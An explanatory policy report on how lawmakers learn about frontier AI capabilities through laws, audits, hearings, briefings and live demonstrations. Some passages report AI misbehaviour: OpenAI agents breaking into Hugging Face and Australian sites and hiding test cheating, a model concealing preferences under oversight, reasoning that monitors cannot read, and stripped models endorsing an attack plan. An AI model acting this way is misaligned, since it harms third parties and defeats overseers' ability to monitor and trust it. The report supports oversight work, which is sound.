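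If a company trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and a better one with 9 × 10^25 operations in 2026, only the older, weaker model would need a transparency report in California. Developers rarely publish these figures, so a legislator often can't tell whether a missing report is a violation or the law never applied. Both models would exceed the EU's threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

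SB 53 has a partial remedy. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, and it must look for ones that outsiders can verify. The legislature would still have to pass a new law to change them.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump told reporters it was morally binding.

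In early December the administration and the companies set dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards should be in place by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

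The accord could produce better evidence than SB 53, because auditors would examine models during training instead of relying only on what a company chooses to write down. But their findings go to the board, and none of the four layers sends them to the government. The administration may hear about them when its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, meets the companies. Congress has no such meetings, and the timetable for safety controls is the only item on the list that companies have promised to announce.

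### What new laws would tell governments

California is considering stricter duties. In September, after the summer's incidents, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules and revived the kill switch from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, released in November, would widen incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training, development and use, and make companies reveal more about AI that helps to build its successors (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Newsom has also signed two laws that set up a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors. Together, these measures would address the problem of developers describing their own models and give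 the state information about models long before release. Apart from the two laws, they are still recommendations.

Three bills in Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills, which differ greatly in what the government would see for itself.

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the company uses them internally or releases them.
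- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before release. Independent verification organizations would do the testing, so officials would depend on the verifiers' reports.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organizations. It sets no binding federal safety standards, which may make one company's results hard to compare with another's.

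Only the SAFE AI Act would give the government its own test results on models that no one outside the company uses. That goes well beyond California's quarterly summaries, because a company could not omit an unflattering assessment or decide how to summarize it. On-site evaluation would require staff and money that CAISI doesn't have. Khan thinks officials could probably organize government testing faster than they could build a private auditing industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. Legislators would still need a clause requiring the regulator to share its findings with them, or the results could remain as closed as CAISI's are now.

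The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only 18 months after it became law. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as they were in November, the longest tasks that models can complete would by then be about 32 times as long.

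## Hearings, closed briefings and legislatures' own experts

Until Congress passes a bill like the SAFE AI Act, members who want to know about unreleased models have to ask people who have seen them, either in public at a hearing or in private at a briefing. They can also consult the few experts who work for Congress, though these experts rarely have access to the models.

### How a congressional hearing works

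The chair of a committee or subcommittee, who belongs to the majority party, sets a hearing's topic and invites most of the witnesses. The minority can usually invite one or two. Between April 8 and June 5, 2025, one witness from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified at three House hearings on AI. The hearings covered competition with China, state regulation and the government's own use of AI, and only the first was about what particular models could do.

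Witnesses submit written testimony, usually at least a day ahead, and then speak for about five minutes. The written version can include data and sources that would take too long to read aloud, but members may hear only the spoken one. House witnesses must disclose recent federal grants and foreign government payments related to the topic, but they don't have to disclose grants from foundations or AI companies.

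Each member then has about five minutes for questions and answers. A witness who needs three minutes to explain how a test works uses most of that time. Members can also send questions for the record, and the witness's written replies become part of the published hearing. Written questions suit technical subjects better because staff can draft them with care and the witness can look up the figures. But the replies may take weeks or months, and by then the company may have a newer model.

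Knowingly making a materially false statement in a committee's investigation or review is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years. A witness under oath can also face a perjury charge. An executive who lied about a test score would therefore risk prosecution. A sincere forecast that turned out wrong would carry no such risk, and an executive who didn't mention a stronger internal model would usually be safe unless a member asked about it. Members could ask every company witness to name the most capable model the company's staff use and compare it with the one on sale.

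### What witnesses have said about capability

The Senate tried a different format in September 2023, when Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first of his AI Insight Forums. The guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, the heads of Google and Nvidia, and union and civil society leaders. Reporters could not attend, and some senators complained that they couldn't speak or ask questions. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* argued that prepared remarks from chief executives were of little use if the aim was to let lawmakers ask questions without fear of looking uninformed.

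People in the room told reporters that Tristan Harris, who campaigns against harmful technology, described removing the safeguards from Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 for $800. He said the model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find the same information online. The senators could not settle the disagreement because no government institute had yet measured how much a model helps a novice.

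Later tests partly supported each man. In spring 2026 Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), got four popular chatbots to produce workable attack plans despite their safeguards. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the information wasn't new, as Zuckerberg had said, but that the chatbots put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. AISI's virology trial also supports Harris, because a model helped novices more than the internet alone did.

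The R Street witness's first hearing, in April 2025, was about DeepSeek, whose R1 model had surprised Washington that January. He told a House Science subcommittee that China's AI was advancing so quickly that the United States could no longer take its lead for granted. He was right about the speed, but CAISI's later tests of DeepSeek's models showed that the United States still led. Capability was only part of his testimony, which ended with an eight-part policy agenda ranging from energy markets to copyright.

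Two months later, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark told the House committee on competition with China that he expected extremely powerful AI within about 18 months and truly transformative technology by the end of 2026. He was close on programming and mathematics, but AI has progressed more slowly on office work that requires judgment. The forecast is hard to score because "transformative" has no agreed test, but a legislator who believed Clark would have been better prepared for 2026 than one who took GPT-5's launch as the start of a plateau.

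The Hugging Face break-in led to a hearing on September 30, 2026, before a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Republican Josh Hawley. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. Four of the five witnesses made claims about what AI can do, and the fifth was a law professor.

| Witness | Claim | How it stands in December 2026 |
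|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter, president of METR | About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in, and agents spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the tests | An account of past events, which METR had already investigated and written up |
| Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Leading companies could fully automate AI research within two years | Undecided until September 2028; "could" also makes it hard to prove wrong |
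| Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI forecaster, now at the AI Futures Project | AI writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic; about a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Right about the code; in November METR thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research |
| Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm | AI isn't inventing new ways to attack industrial control systems, but it makes attacks faster and easier | Fits the case he described |

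Gaudette's example was an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system steered the attacker toward the network that runs the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette's claim covered only industrial systems. AI does find new weaknesses elsewhere. The OpenAI agent behind the July break-in exploited a previously unknown software flaw, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*.

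Much of the questioning was about who should pay for the damage and whether stricter rules would help China. The clearest answer on capability came when Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI was from communicating in a form that humans can't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. He explained that researchers had seen one OpenAI model reason in something other than plain English the year before, and that they have no reliable way to monitor such reasoning.

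No witness worked for OpenAI, so senators heard from outsiders with limited access. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, complains that METR could investigate only one of several incidents and had only six days on OpenAI's premises. Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies may never report many such incidents. Hawley had also written to Altman with 16 questions, with answers due the day after the hearing, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

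Committees can subpoena a reluctant witness, though they usually try an invitation first. House Democrats were planning a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they regained the House in November's midterms. LaCasse notes that Democrats whose committees already oversee AI might resist the plan.

### Roundtables and private briefings

A roundtable has fewer rules than a hearing. In April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee brought lawmakers together with AI executives, academics and people who use AI in large companies. According to Rep. Min's office, the experts all stressed how capable AI was and how fast it was improving, but they disagreed about the danger. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether the country might be engineering its own destruction. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government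 to fund safety research seriously.

Several members brought up Anthropic's Mythos model, which they knew from the company's announcement. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee a classified briefing on their new models' hacking skills and what those skills meant for critical infrastructure. The models were Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI was releasing in stages. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* described these as among the first such briefings. The briefings also covered a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

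These briefings were early enough to be useful, since the staff heard about models that the public could not yet use. But the briefings were for staff with clearances, and outsiders can't compare what the companies said there with what happened later. The best available check is AISI's test of Mythos Preview, published that month.

OpenAI told Axios that it had briefed the White House and several House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said that it regularly briefs congressional staff on capabilities. Most legislative offices get no comparable briefings from independent testers, although campaign groups such as ControlAI also brief privately.

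On July 21, 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global public affairs, announced that Altman would brief the administration and lawmakers the following week on the next generation of models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) quotes him as promising "some really interesting capabilities", particularly for work. If he meant GPT-6, METR's November results supported his claim, and a lawmaker who heard it in late July did so about ten weeks before the public got the model.

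OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on the day Lehane spoke. Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were due to meet Senator Mark Warner the following week, and Warner's spokesperson would not reveal the agenda. Anyone who asked Altman about the incident then would have had only OpenAI's version, because METR did not publish its investigation until August 26.

Some private briefings leave the companies out. On September 16, Senator Bernie Sanders invited his colleagues to hear from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the break-in. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the session was to last an hour. Sanders, who was campaigning for a pause in AI development, invited them to a discussion of "extraordinary dangers". Tegmark told Fox afterwards that lawmakers were taking AI risks more seriously, according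 to Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*.

### How far to trust a company's account

Company witnesses know things that nobody else does, because they have used models months before release, seen which tests went badly and learned how much of their company's research AI already does. An independent tester can't learn as much in six days on site.

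But they usually want something from the people they brief. When Lehane announced Altman's visit, the administration was weeks from finishing its framework for reviewing new models. He argued that the success of the Chinese model Kimi K3 showed the need for a single national standard and a process for getting leading models to cybersecurity specialists. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was in Washington that week to promote his own plan for a regulator. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. These figures cover all the companies' lobbying, not only their lobbying on AI.

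A company that praises its models may win customers, investors and government contracts, but it may also alarm lawmakers into regulating it. It therefore has good reason to describe a model as both powerful and well controlled, so lawmakers should be most skeptical of the claim that it is well controlled. OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in deserves more trust than Lehane's promise of interesting capabilities because the disclosure hurt the company. Claims about capability are also easier to check once a model is out. Anthropic's claims about Mythos largely held up in AISI's tests.

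Chip makers have a similar conflict of interest. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, told Transformer that Nvidia's view of chip rules was "obviously prejudiced by their revenue strategy". Its engineers may still be right about chips. In the first week of December, members of Congress sharply criticized Huang at a series of hearings, according to Hashim and colleagues. Unlike a private meeting, a hearing lets members challenge an executive in front of the press.

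Independent experts have aims of their own too. Kokotajlo used his five minutes partly to ask the government to move computing power away from automating AI research. The R Street witness wanted Congress to pause state AI laws. Speakers who already agree with each other will sound equally convincing whether they are right or wrong. If Sanders's briefing had included a respected skeptic, senators could have heard the best arguments on both sides and asked which facts the experts disputed.

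### Experts who work for the legislature

Congress once had an agency for this kind of question, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it in 1972, and it produced about 750 reports over 23 years. Committee chairs requested the reports, and a board of a dozen legislators from both parties had to approve them, which gave each side some protection against partisan studies. OTA could also give quick answers when a committee couldn't wait for a long report.

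Congress closed OTA in 1995 as part of Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. The office then cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who argued in 2018 for reviving it, now thinks an equivalent would cost closer to $100 million. This is a tiny share of the federal budget, but voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to argue for more.

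Other agencies took over some of OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), with roughly 600 staff, answers members' questions in confidence and writes neutral reports on almost any topic. It works mainly from published material, so it can explain what METR or CAISI found but doesn't test models itself. GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

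GAO's chatbot tests show that a legislature can investigate AI without a developer's agreement. Its investigators reported to Congress instead of to a ministry or a company. Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, began preparing hearings after the results came out, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. But GAO ran the tests in spring, dated its report October 16 and released it on November 18, by which time ChatGPT had moved to a new generation of models. GAO also didn't compare the chatbots with older ones, so its findings show how easily people could get around the safeguards but not whether AI was improving.

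Some other legislatures still have the kind of technology assessment office that Congress gave up. The German parliament's office published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT came out. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has existed since 1989. Its best-known product is a four-page briefing that outside experts review before publication, which suits an MP's small office. POST's small team can summarize what AISI publishes, but it has no more right than MPs do to see what AISI does not publish. British select committees also invite anyone to submit written evidence, so their chairs have less control than American chairs over who gets heard.

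Fellowships bring technical people into legislative offices, usually for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science sent its first seven fellows to Congress in 1973. TechCongress has placed more than 100 technologists with members and committees since 2016. That is about ten a year for a Congress with 535 voting members, so most offices have never had a TechCongress fellow. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's foundation trains mid-career staff through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, partly because he thinks technical talent is especially scarce on the right. He says aides often come to him after their boss has told them to "do something on AI" and nothing more.

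A fellow who understands testing can tell a member that a score came from a saturated benchmark, or draft a difficult question for an executive. Few fellows will have seen an unreleased model. Critics say that too many fellowships have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks outside funding for fellows is mostly good, especially if some of them stay in government, but he asks why Congress relies on others for expertise it could hire itself. One reason is that the people who know the newest models best can earn far more at the companies that make them.

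### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

A caucus is an informal group of members of Congress with a shared interest. The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus says its purpose is to inform policymakers about advances in AI, and it brings in speakers from universities, government and business. On November 19, 2026, George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer, who also co-chairs the older group, launched a second one, the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

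The new caucus started with 29 members, including three co-chairs. Eight are Republicans: co-chair Moran of Texas and seven of the other 26 members. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls the seven Republicans' membership notable because the White House opposes regulating AI. The eight include Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to write CAISI into law.

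*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) says that after a significant AI safety incident or development, the caucus will bring together developers, technical experts and government officials to brief members and their staff and identify possible policy responses. Between incidents, the caucus will keep offices informed about new developments and connect them with outside experts. It will also give members who don't sit on the relevant committees, and who get few briefings of their own, a way to take part. After the Hugging Face break-in, a session like this could have presented both OpenAI's and METR's accounts to the same members.

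House caucuses have no subpoena power, so a company can turn down the caucus's invitation, as Altman turned down Hawley's. They also have no staff or budget of their own. The co-chairs want legislation on AI safety, which will probably influence whom they invite. Incidents are the clearest trigger for a briefing, so large capability gains that harm nobody, such as the jump to week-long programming tasks, could get less attention.

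Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a Republican member of the caucus, have a bill that would address this last problem. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would track how well frontier systems can do AI research by themselves, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office.

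## Live demonstrations for lawmakers

Live demonstrations let lawmakers see what a model can do instead of taking a witness's word for it, as they have to at a hearing. Sometimes they type the requests themselves. Congress has hosted several of these sessions since early 2025, and some members came away alarmed.

### How a demonstration differs from an evaluation

A successful live demonstration shows an audience that a model can carry out a task under the conditions the presenter set up. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed, how much it would cost, or whether it would work against a defended target. Evaluators try to answer those questions by counting failures as well as successes and by giving several models the same tasks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, similarly says that one completed run can be valuable evidence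 that something is feasible but reveal little about rare, serious failures.

Some evaluations also consist of a single run, but the testers document it. For *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, and it succeeded. They also read the log of its work and reported what someone who saw only the finished app would have missed. The agent had forgotten where to find some login details, so a person had to step in, and it had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

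### What members of Congress have seen

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, held an exhibition in a House office building on February 24, 2025. Teams from 14 universities presented to congressional staff and to Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. According to CAIP's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025), visitors tried AI tools that designed new viruses, faked audio recordings and misrepresented where drones were deployed.

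Students from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, brought two of the exhibits, which the group describes in *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025*. One used synthetic voices to phone businesses and keep them talking. The students planned to play recordings of earlier calls and to make a live one "when feasible". The other drew on a published experiment in which a model concealed its preferences when it detected human oversight. Some of what the staff saw was therefore past results.

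On April 22, 2026, researchers from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha and funded by the Department of Homeland Security, let House members question AI models whose safeguards had been removed. The session was closed, but members spoke to reporters afterwards, and the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) reprints Politico's report from that day. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, said he had asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. Axios reported that the session gave committee members new urgency about regulating AI.

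NCITE also gave reporters a comparison of two models asked to plan an attack on a public celebration. The model with its safeguards in place refused, and the one without them produced a plan. This is better evidence than an answer from the second model alone, because it shows what the safeguards were preventing. But an answer may be wrong, and a congressman can't tell whether instructions for a nuclear bomb would work. NCITE also concealed the models' names, so the audience couldn't tell how old or capable the models were.

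On September 1, NCITE returned with seven laptop stations for an all-day event open to the whole House. NCITE (2026) describes three staffers who asked a model for an attack plan and then asked whether they should carry it out. The model told them to go ahead. "It's a real wake-up call," one of them said. Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, had not known that such models existed. The visitors learned that anyone can download a model that will help with a terrorist attack, which matters for policy, but they learned much less about how far the strongest models had advanced, because the best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones.

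On May 13, 2026, five weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic demonstrated the model to members of the House Homeland Security Committee in a closed briefing, separate from the one it had given committee staff in April. In a June interview, Garbarino said Anthropic had told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty the accounts, and that it "went and did it". The model also found and fixed the flaw, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026). The News International's *It's scary* (2026) quotes him as adding that "95% of my colleagues don't understand what the hell's going on". He wanted Congress to act but said he didn't know what the answer was.

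Several of the members who most needed to see the demonstration were absent. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, missed the briefing, as did the chair of its cybersecurity subcommittee and that subcommittee's senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez. Ramirez was to get a summary from staff instead of seeing the demonstration herself.

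There seem to be no reports of a comparable session for British MPs or members of the European Parliament. The nearest British counterpart is a test that an official described as a demonstration. Computer Weekly quotes Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, on the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview completed for AISI. "It was a system that hacked," he said, stressing that it had done more than answer a question about hacking. He also said that no model had done it before. Live demonstrations usually don't include such comparisons with earlier models.

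### What one emptied bank account proves

A lawmaker may conclude from Garbarino's account that by May 2026 a model could complete a theft on at least one system after a short instruction. That is a serious finding, but the "bank" was presumably a test system, so the theft doesn't show what would happen at a real bank, where staff and software watch for unusual transfers.

| Question | What the demonstration showed | What a lawmaker could request |
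|---|---|---|
| Can the model do this at all? | Yes, on a system Anthropic chose | A description of the system and its weaknesses |
| How often does it succeed? | Only that it succeeded once | The number of attempts, including rehearsals, and how many failed |
| How much did people help? | Only the help the members could see | A log of every instruction and correction |
| What does a theft cost? | Nothing | The cost of all the attempts, divided by the number of successes |
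| Would defenders stop it? | Nothing, unless the test system had defenders | A second run against a monitored system |
| Could an older model do it? | Nothing | Several runs of the previous model on the same task |

A criminal can profit even with a low success rate. If an attempt cost $100 and worked one time in ten, each successful theft would cost about $1,000 on average, which is little compared with what a bank account can hold.

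AISI had answered most of these questions for a different task several weeks earlier. It reported how many attempts succeeded, compared Mythos Preview with an older model and stated that nobody was defending the simulated network. Members could have used its published results to question Anthropic. One attendee told CyberScoop that members focused on preserving America's lead in AI and asked whether federal agencies were using Mythos. The attendee mentioned no questions about failures.

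How much a successful demonstration tells lawmakers also depends on how the presenter prepared it. Suppose a lawmaker doesn't know whether a model succeeds at a task nine times in ten or one time in ten. Success on a single live attempt is nine times as likely at the higher rate, so it is fairly good evidence that the model is reliable. Now suppose the presenter instead tries the task 20 times in private and plays a recording of the best run. Even a model that works one time in ten has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once, so the recording hardly helps the lawmaker tell a reliable model from an unreliable one. A live attempt avoids this problem, but the presenter may still have picked the task after finding out which ones the model does well.

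### Who decides what the audience sees

CAIP expected its exhibition to "help motivate Congress to pass legislation". The MIT students attached policy recommendations to both exhibits, including mandatory outside audits of frontier models. NCITE studies terrorism, so its visitors saw plans for attacks but no examples of the same models doing something useful.

Other organizers choose demonstrations that show AI's benefits. The Congressional App Challenge, a programming competition for students, brings hundreds of them to the Capitol to show lawmakers the apps they have built. Its invitation, *See how Congress is actually learning AI*, criticizes "the apocalyptic warnings of AI doomers" and promises AI that solves real problems in members' districts. Someone who attended only that event and someone who attended only NCITE's could both accurately describe what they saw and still disagree completely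 about AI.

Anthropic had its own reasons for choosing this task. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after it resisted some military uses of its models, and CISA, the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks, reportedly wasn't using Mythos. A demonstration in which the model repairs the flaw it has just exploited is a good argument for giving such agencies access. Garbarino came to that conclusion, saying the government needed frontier models to protect its systems. He may well be right, but he reached this view after watching a task Anthropic had chosen.

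A demonstration can also sound more alarming when it is retold. CAIP wrote in its press release that tools at its exhibition had "misrepresented drone deployments", but later wrote on its events page that visitors had seen how AI can "seize control of armed drones". Descriptions of the Mythos briefing differ in a similar way. An aide who attended said it showed how AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities", while Garbarino described emptied accounts. Both may be accurate, but they would give colleagues who weren't there different ideas of the model. A written record of the demonstration would let those colleagues check what happened.

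### Why a staged success can't reveal a plateau

An audience's reaction to a live demonstration doesn't show whether AI is improving. If AI had stopped improving the day Anthropic finished Mythos Preview, Anthropic could have repeated the bank demonstration every month since then and impressed each new audience just as much. Visitors to NCITE's sessions were as shocked in September as in April, but that doesn't show whether the models became more capable in between. NCITE did offer one trend, that no models of this kind existed in 2023 and more than 5,000 do now. That count measures how easy the models are to get, and it would keep rising even if every new one were no better than the last.

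Running an older model alongside the new one helps, but one run of each isn't enough. If both models succeed at the task half the time, there is a one in four chance that the old one fails and the new one succeeds, and the audience will wrongly conclude that the new one is better. Kapoor and colleagues warn that in evaluations with only a few runs, the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents.

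Defenders of demonstrations can reply that many politicians hold a simpler belief, that AI can't do anything serious. One success refutes that belief, however many other attempts fail. A staffer who thinks ChatGPT is only good for recipes doesn't need a success rate to learn that a newer model can break into a computer system. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that measuring average performance requires large samples, but finding the limit of what agents can do requires looking at their best case. A capability that works today only under favorable conditions may soon become widespread, so an early success gives governments time to prepare.

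A live demonstration can refute the claim that AI can't do a task, but refuting the claim that AI has stopped improving also requires evidence that earlier models couldn't do it. That evidence usually comes from published tests, and a presenter could supply it in a minute by showing older models' results on the same task before starting the live run. A lawmaker who accepts that models can rob a bank may still believe that banks and police will cope, and watching another successful theft won't settle that question.

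### How demonstrations affect the people who watch them

After the September event, Pedro Allende, the Homeland Security Department's under secretary for science and technology, said that "seeing is believing" and that typing a request into a model was "irreplaceable" for a member of Congress. The most relevant experiments, which tested members of the public, suggest that people can believe too much of what they see.

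The best evidence comes from robotics, where companies publish videos that sometimes conceal a human operator. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, showed such videos to 9,341 people in six countries. Without any explanation, viewers judged correctly whether a person was controlling the robot only 52 percent of the time, about the same as chance. In 43.5 percent of their answers, they thought the robot could do its task in more demanding surroundings than it could. A note disclosing human control or computer-generated images reduced that share by only 1.6 percentage points. When viewers later watched videos without notes, those who had seen notes earlier were still slightly better at spotting human control, but no longer measurably better at judging the robots' abilities. All the genuine videos came from the institute where Nakajima worked,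 so other companies' videos might mislead people more or less.

Vivid material can also raise concern even if the event it describes never happened. In an experiment led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that every story raised concern, but stories about a single victim raised it more than those with statistics because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only invented one, while the others came from news reports. A live demonstration might have a stronger or weaker effect than these written stories.

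Hands-on use doesn't always alarm people. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment in which some of 1,041 working-age adults in Britain used generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk and became more positive about it, and they also showed more support for progressive social policies. A demonstration of an ordinary chatbot and one of a model planning a bombing are likely to push people's opinions in different directions, even if the models have similar capabilities.

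Ward's and Haslberger's experiments measured how people felt, but only Nakajima checked whether viewers' beliefs about a machine's abilities were correct. Her results suggest that one warning at the start of a session will do little. A presenter could instead keep a short note on the screen throughout, stating which parts are recorded, what help the model received and how many attempts failed.

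## Cases in which governments learned late

Four events from 2025 and 2026 show how well the channels carried news that, unlike a demonstration, nobody had arranged for lawmakers. Two involved new models, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that could do more than many officials expected. In the other two, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and gained access to Australian government websites. The break-ins are also evidence of AI capabilities because they showed what agents could do to real systems.

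News like this can fail to reach a government in four ways:

- nobody had looked at the evidence
- whoever found it had no duty to tell
- the message was secret
- the message arrived, but nobody acted on it

The table shows roughly when each group learned of each event.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Mythos Preview | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Released January 20, 2025 | Announced April 7, 2026 | Began July 11, 2026 | June 18, 2026 |
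| Developer | By November 2024 | By late February 2026 | About a week after it began | By August 12 |
| Outside testers | CAISI published its first results in September 2025 | AISI published results within two weeks | METR, from July 29 | Australia's AI Safety Institute, about September 19 |
| Ministers or legislators | January 2025, with everyone else | Some US officials before the announcement, congressional staff in April | July 21, as far as the public record shows | Prime minister's office, about September 19 |
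| Public | January 2025 | Late March, through a leak | July 16 for the break-in, July 21 for OpenAI's part in it | September 23 |
| What carried the news | The press and the stock market | Company briefings and an announcement | The victim's disclosure, then OpenAI's | An email to a public inbox |

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download, on the day Donald Trump returned to office. R1 reasons through a problem step by step before it answers, as OpenAI's o1-preview had done four months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests it did about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming. Within a week, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US download chart, Nvidia lost about $590 billion of its market value in a day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

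DeepSeek had hidden very little. In November 2024 it let the public try a preview of R1 that scored close to o1-preview. On December 26 it published V3, the base model for R1, with a paper that put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. In January, many people still took the figure for the full cost.

Trend data had pointed for some time to a cheaper model as good as GPT-4. In March 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with about a sixth of the computing power by the time V3 came out, 21 months after GPT-4 (2^(21/8) is about 6). Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power the two models used differ by roughly that factor.

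The trend data were less useful for predicting how quickly DeepSeek would copy OpenAI's newest method. In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models were about a year behind the best closed ones, but R1 came only four months after o1-preview. Officials who had studied both estimates would have been more surprised by how soon R1 appeared than by its price.

It isn't clear whether anyone in the White House had seen the estimates. They were public, but no government institute had published a test of a DeepSeek model, and many of the officials who might have followed the company that autumn left office on the day R1 came out. The first full International AI Safety Report, published nine days after R1, could not fill the gap because it covered evidence only up to early December. The main failure was that nobody in government had the job of following such developments. Dario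 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that January that V3 should have drawn attention a month earlier and that his own company had noticed it. He was arguing for tighter chip controls on China, but his point about V3 doesn't depend on that argument.

### Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by late February, about six weeks before the company announced it. In late March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement publicly accessible online. In the draft, Anthropic warned about the model's hacking skills, so attentive officials had nearly two weeks' notice before the official announcement.

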